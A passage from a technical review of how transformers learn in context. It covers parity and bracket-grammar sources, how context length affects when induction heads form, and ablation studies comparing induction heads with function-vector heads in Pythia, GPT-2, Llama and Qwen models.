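In the parity automaton, every 1 switches the state between even and odd, so the oldest token matters as much as the newest. Parity can therefore distinguish a recursive update from a computation over a finite window of recent tokens, which is hard to do with hidden Markov sources where the influence of old observations fades.

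Makkuva presents a proof by Liu and colleagues that a transformer with about $\log T$ layers can follow any automaton for $T$ steps by combining neighbouring steps in pairs. Parity needs only a fixed number of layers, because a head that attends equally to all positions can count the ones and an MLP block can check whether the count is odd. Some other automata probably need more layers as sequences grow, but this limit depends on an unproven conjecture and applies only beyond some unknown length.

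A context-free grammar builds sequences from rules that can contain themselves. Makkuva's example produces nested brackets:

$$S \to \varepsilon \;\mid\; [S] \;\mid\; (S)$$

The symbol $S$ becomes either nothing or a pair of brackets with another $S$ inside. After ( [ ( the brackets must close in the order ) ] ), but after [ ( ( the order is ) ) ]. The token after the first closing bracket therefore depends on the nesting, and bigram counts cannot predict it. A model could instead track the depth, which is the number of brackets still open. After ( [ the depth is 2. The latest opening bracket that brought the depth to 2 is the [, so the next closing bracket must be ]. To use depth, a head must match positions by a number that the model has to calculate first, whereas an induction head matches them by token.

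Grammars can also state rules for whole categories of words. Suppose a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb. With probability 1/2 the noun phrase is a single noun, and otherwise it is a noun, the word "near" and another noun phrase. Each noun is singular or plural with equal probability, and the verb must agree with the first noun. A rule that looks only at the last noun picks the right verb form 75% of the time, because it is always right when there is one noun and right half the time otherwise. A window of four tokens raises this to 87.5%, and no fixed window reaches 100%.

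If the experimenter draws each sequence's grammar from a known set, standard parsing algorithms can still calculate the Bayes-optimal prediction. Such a source would keep this main advantage of Markov chains while adding dependencies over unlimited distances and rules that apply to categories, but it would still contain no facts about the world.

### When findings from two set-ups disagree

Training time, context length and the number of chains all affected which strategy the model used. Park and colleagues therefore warn that an account of in-context learning based on one configuration may not predict what a model does in another, and that researchers should not treat a finding as universal without evidence that it is.

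Park and colleagues used a single Markov source as a shared task and reproduced both the diversity threshold and transient generalisation, which other researchers had found on separate tasks. When two findings disagree, researchers can use a controlled setting like this to change one condition at a time and see which one explains the difference.

The effect of context length is a good example of such a disagreement. In the theories of Gibson and colleagues and of Muşat and colleagues, longer contexts delay the induction head. Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite on web text. If $B$ is the number of sequences in each update and $C$ the number of tokens in each sequence, induction heads appeared after about

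$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

updates. With 16 sequences per update, that is about 6,600 updates for contexts of 256 tokens and 2,800 for contexts of 1,024. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed at all.

Part of the conflict comes from measuring training in updates rather than tokens. Longer contexts put more tokens into each update, so the 6,600 updates at the shorter context use 27 million tokens, while the 2,800 at the longer context use 46 million. Counted in tokens, a longer context delays the induction head on text as well. Muşat and colleagues assume that every update uses the exact average gradient, so extra tokens per update bring no benefit in their theory.

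Aoyama and colleagues also point out that a longer text contains more repeated pairs, which should help, but makes the right match harder to find. They suggest that the added repetition and the extra tokens per update outweigh this difficulty on natural text, while tasks with a single correct match mainly expose the difficulty. Their evidence that repetition helps is mixed. When they varied the share of passages with repeated pairs at a fixed context length, more repetition made induction heads stronger but did not make them form significantly earlier. This result also doesn't confirm Muşat and colleagues' suggestion that clustered items speed up formation.

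If only the number of tokens per update mattered, $B$ and $C$ would have the same exponent. The larger exponent for $C$ suggests that context length has a further benefit, although the difference may come partly from the largest batches, where adding sequences made little difference. An experiment with a Markov source could settle this by lengthening the context while reducing the batch to keep tokens per update constant, then changing the vocabulary size to vary how many earlier matches each token has.

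## Which heads matter in language models

Pretrained language models contain attention heads that fit the definition of an induction head, but their presence doesn't show how much the models rely on them. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Later experiments support the proposal for one measure of in-context learning and contradict it for another.

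### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In language models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short window early on, when the models also acquired most of their in-context learning. When a change to the architecture altered whether or when induction heads could form, in-context learning shifted to match.

The proposal covers more than literal copying. It holds that the same kind of circuit can match a token with one that is merely similar, then predict something similar to what followed it. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

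| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the evidence is mostly about timing, and any other component that formed in the same window would show the same correlation. The researchers acknowledged this risk.

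Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the fall in loss between tokens 50 and 500. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and then a new input. Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average.

### Heads that carry a summary of the task

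The correct continuation of the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" is "Cairo", which is not in the prompt, so a head that copies tokens cannot produce it. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. found that language models form a compact vector for such a task. This vector, called a function vector, comes from a few attention heads, and adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

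Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. To score a head $a$ on a task $t$, they averaged its output over intact prompts for that task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that Greece might go with Beijing, and inserted the average into the model's run on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$:

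$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = \big\langle f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y] \big\rangle$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$, and the angle brackets denote an average over prompts and tasks. If the probability of "Cairo" is 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the insertion, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. The induction score is the usual attention score on repeated random tokens.

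The induction heads and function-vector heads were the top 2% of heads on each score, or about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B. In seven of the models no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The scores are still related, since in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

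In most of the models, adding the summed function vector to a shuffled prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. It failed in Pythia 2.8B, which Yin and Steinhardt tentatively attribute to the small size of that model's heads. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes a separate vector for each prompt instead of averaging over many prompts, and tests it on prompts with no examples.

Choosing the heads with the highest scores would also leave out any relevant head that pushes against the correct answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) sorts the heads of three Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, into writers and cancellers, whose effects have opposite signs.

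### Ablating one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. Ablating induction heads still lowered accuracy more than ablating random ones. Earlier studies had found the same, including one by Bansal and colleagues of a 66-billion-parameter model.

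Ablating induction heads and ablating function-vector heads had increasingly similar effects as the number of ablated heads grew, because the two scores are correlated. If a typical function-vector head is in the top 10% for induction, ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes many function-vector heads.

They therefore repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when ablating induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when ablating function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

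The loss at later tokens gave a different result. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the two effects were closer in larger models. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than ablating random heads.

Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from the choice of measure. Ordinary text repeats itself, and every repetition that a model predicts correctly lowers the loss at later positions. Suppose copying saves 2 nats on 30% of the tokens at position 500 and nothing on the rest. The average loss there falls by 0.6 nats, even if the model cannot learn a new task from examples. An accuracy test on capitals counts only the answer, so copying helps only if an earlier example has the same answer.

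The exclusion rule is less strict than it sounds. In the seven models where the top groups didn't overlap, it exempted none of the top 2% of function-vector heads, many of which had fairly high induction scores. The experiment shows that heads specialised in induction are dispensable for these few-shot tasks, but not that function-vector heads work without any matching of earlier tokens.

### Heads that change during training

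The Pythia models come with checkpoints saved during training, so Yin and Steinhardt could follow individual heads over time. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined while their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

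They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads, long before the function-vector heads appeared, which fits this idea. However, some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. They also consider that the changing heads may combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Against this, they point out that ablating function-vector heads without significant induction scores still hurts accuracy, though this argument depends on how well the exclusion rule removes heads that perform induction.

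Checkpoints show the order in which heads develop but not whether one kind depends on the other. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 1-billion-parameter models without the training signal for copying. The method, HAPAX, skips the loss at every position where the last two tokens have already occurred together, in that order, earlier in the context. In the running example A B A C A B B A, it skips positions 6 and 8, which complete a second A B and a second B A. This removed 31.7% of the positions in the training text from the loss.

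At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The number of skipped positions did not cause this gap. After 5,000 steps, a model that skipped as many positions as HAPAX, but chose them at random, repeated tokens correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks that require a new answer instead of a copied one, with five examples per prompt. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears in the examples. They also ran a version that excluded examples with the same answer as the test item.

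| Accuracy | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, correct answer excluded from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard prompts | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| The same three tasks, correct answer excluded | 4.7% | 18.1% |

On the sentence-level tasks, nearly all of the ordinary model's accuracy depended on the correct answer appearing among the examples. The ordinary and HAPAX models began to improve at similar points in training when that answer was excluded. The HAPAX model also developed function-vector heads, and its few-shot accuracy depended on them. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

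The HAPAX model's higher accuracy with the answer excluded may not mean that it learns tasks better. At every position that still counts in training, the next token has not followed the current token before. In the running example, the current token has an earlier match at only two counted positions, 4 and 7, and copying would give the wrong token at both. Training should therefore teach the model to avoid earlier continuations, as well as giving it less practice at copying. In a few-shot prompt, the earlier answers all follow a colon, so the model would avoid repeating them after the next colon, which helps if the correct answer is not among them.

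The main result doesn't depend on that comparison. The model learned to use examples without the sudden rise in copying that normally comes first. But it still had some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a little induction is necessary. The main comparison also used only one training run per condition.

HAPAX also supports the conclusion about measures. The difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 rose suddenly in the ordinary model and appeared to get worse in the HAPAX model, although the two models had similar few-shot accuracy. When Şahin and colleagues counted only positions where copying gives the wrong token, the sudden rise disappeared and the models no longer differed significantly.

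### More induction heads, or fewer

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* reports the opposite intervention, which adds practice at copying by mixing short snippets into ordinary training text. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order, in reverse, or in a direction chosen at random. At the start of training, half of the text passages had a snippet before them, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size used the same amount of compute.

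The snippets made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the best snippet model averaged 24.3 and the model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2. The natural-text model was clearly better on 19 tasks of the kind used to study function vectors. The table shows how much the score on those tasks changed when the researchers ablated the strongest induction head in each layer, or the same number of random heads. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss on held-out text, so lower is better.

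| Training data, 1 billion parameters | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −19.5% | −4.0% | 14.1 |
| Forward copies added | −14.5% | −2.6% | 14.9 |
| Backward copies added | −12.9% | +0.7% | 14.9 |
| Both added | −8.7% | −4.0% | 14.9 |

The paper concludes that more induction activity does not make a model depend on it more. That conclusion fits the smaller models best, because at 1 billion parameters the natural-text model had more heads with positive induction scores, 12 against 6. However, the smallest models are a noisy test, since ablating random heads at 0.13 billion parameters improved the natural-text model's score by 17%.

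The 19.5% drop may not conflict with the finding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot accuracy, because these ablations did not exclude heads that also score highly as function-vector heads. Some of the tasks also ask for an item from a list in the prompt, which copying can supply. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that which heads matter depends on the task. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the heads important for question answering tended to overlap more with induction heads, while those important for translation overlapped little in the two Llama models. The pattern did not hold for every model and dataset.

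How much a model uses induction heads depends on its architecture as well as its size. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared a standard 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model with two others of the same effective depth. One began training with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers. The other applied eight of its layers twice. Ablating induction heads lowered few-shot performance and raised the loss at later tokens more in these two models than in the standard one, though function-vector heads remained important. In the grown model, the strongest induction heads mostly descended from heads that had shown the behaviour in early stages, so duplication had spread them through the network.

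An added component can also do the work of induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying head to models with 1.7 billion parameters. On a 128-token test sequence, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but the models with the copying head copied better.

### Copying tokens and copying words

In a Markov chain, a token has no meaning apart from its transition probabilities, so a model can copy only the token itself. In text, a word may consist of several tokens, and a model can repeat either the exact tokens or the word's meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found separate heads for the two. Token-level induction heads are vital for copying nonsense. Concept-level induction heads attend to the ends of multi-token words, copy whole words and carry out tasks such as word-by-word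 translation. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase passages that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

This gives some support to the idea that induction extends beyond literal matches, though different heads handle the more abstract ones. It also means that the random-token tests researchers use to find induction heads can miss the concept-level ones.

### Choosing among several earlier matches

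To predict the next token in a higher-order Markov chain, a model has to match more than the current token. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, gave pretrained models a similar problem. They arranged the same few tokens into several fixed chunks, such as a b c, b c a and c b a, and repeated the chunks in random order. Here, c comes before a in the second chunk but before b in the third. In the main experiment, each of four eight-token chunks occurred eight times. A harder version also arranged the chunks into longer repeating patterns.

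Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence. Induction heads in earlier layers attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Some induction heads in later layers gradually came to attend to the successors from the right chunk. When Saanum and colleagues zeroed all the induction heads, the accuracy of the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest model lost most of its accuracy. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads are essential here because the correct token has nearly always followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

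Saanum and colleagues next looked for the heads that provide later induction heads with information about which chunk applies. From the outputs of several heads, a linear classifier could detect with over 90% accuracy whether the current chunk was the same as the one before it. One of these heads, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attends one step back. When it was ablated, an induction head in the next layer still found successors but almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. If the ablated head had supplied only the previous token, the induction head should have stopped finding successors. Chains of one-step heads may therefore carry information from further back, much as extra layers let the toy circuits use earlier context. The researchers found evidence of the same mechanism in four other models with up to 3 billion parameters.

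Another test used 16 ambiguous sentences. One mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco, and ends with "After seeing the Alamo, I realized how much I liked San". A head in a later layer attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in an early layer attended to both about equally. Some of the other sentences require general knowledge, such as which of two authors named Stephen writes fiction. Matching preceding tokens cannot resolve those, so other parts of the network must also influence the head's attention.

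### Inducing an operation instead of a token

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. Six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters all learned from the examples to add the extra one, and did better with more examples. For the circuit, Ye and colleagues used path patching in Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters. They propose these steps:

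1. At each equals sign, the early layers work out the ordinary sum, for example 2.
2. At the answer that follows, which is 3, previous-token heads attend back to the equals sign. The position now holds information about both the expected and the actual answer.
3. At the last equals sign, heads in later layers attend to the earlier answers and copy the difference between expected and actual.
4. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum, 6, to give 7.

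The circuit is laid out like an induction circuit, but its later heads retrieve the operation "add one" instead of a token. Ye and colleagues call them function-induction heads. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model was right 86% of the time. Replacing the outputs of six such heads with their outputs on a prompt with ordinary sums reduced accuracy to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

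Nine heads together produce the shift. One raises the output for $x+1$, another lowers it for $x$, and a third favours all digits above $x$. Six of the nine also contribute when the model shifts letters of the alphabet or the labels of multiple-choice answers.

These heads help less in base-8 addition, where the ordinary sum needs changing only if the units digits add up to 8 or more. The model learned the adjustment better than the condition for using it. It correctly left the sum alone in 93 of 100 cases that needed no change. In the two kinds of case that did need a change, it made the right one only 16 times out of 100 and 14 times out of 100.

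In Llama 2, the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found are all before layer 20, so the two sets do not overlap. Ye and colleagues suggest that the late heads are used only when a task has a second step. If so, the standard few-shot tasks would not reveal them, because most of those tasks map an input directly to an answer. The circuit falls somewhat short of the full model in tests of faithfulness and completeness.

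### Which toy circuits language models contain

These experiments, together with the tests on hidden Markov sources by Dai and colleagues, allow a comparison with the circuits from small models.

| Toy circuit | Evidence in language models | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | Found, through attention patterns and ablations | 7 billion parameters with the exclusion rule (Yin and Steinhardt); 66 billion without it (Bansal and colleagues) |
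| Matching several preceding tokens | Found in outline; the exact way of storing the tokens is unknown | 3 billion (Saanum and colleagues) |
| Averaging over matches to estimate transition probabilities | Analogue: patching in a bigram estimate changes the prediction | 1.7 billion (Dai and colleagues) |
| Belief about a hidden state | Analogue: readable from the activations, but patching works only in some layers and models | 1.7 billion (Dai and colleagues) |
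| Attention output that identifies a training source | Analogue: function vectors | 70 billion (Todd and colleagues); 7 billion in the comparison with induction heads (Yin and Steinhardt) |
| Packing several tokens into one vector | Untested | None |
| Selecting one lag for a whole sequence | Untested | None |
| Start token that supplies pseudo-counts | Untested | None |

Function vectors resemble the attention output that Gibson and colleagues patched from a run on one training chain into a run on another, because inserting either one changes which task or source the model acts on. In a small model that uses retrieval, this output can only select among the training sources, all of which the experimenter knows, but nobody has a complete list of sources for a language model. Off-by-one addition is unlikely to be a memorised task, so a language model probably builds it from parts, which the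 retrieval strategy cannot do.

One head in Qwen2.5-1.5B is a candidate for packing because it attends to several preceding tokens at once. But a packed vector must also preserve the order of those tokens, and the attention pattern doesn't show whether this head preserves it.

The start token's role would be fairly easy to test in language models. Many heads attend strongly to this token, which researchers commonly interpret as the head doing nothing. In the toy circuit, attention to the start token shrinks as the number of matches grows, and researchers could look for the same decline in a pretrained model's induction heads. They would also have to check what the start token contributes to the output, because any head that gives it a fixed score would show the decline.
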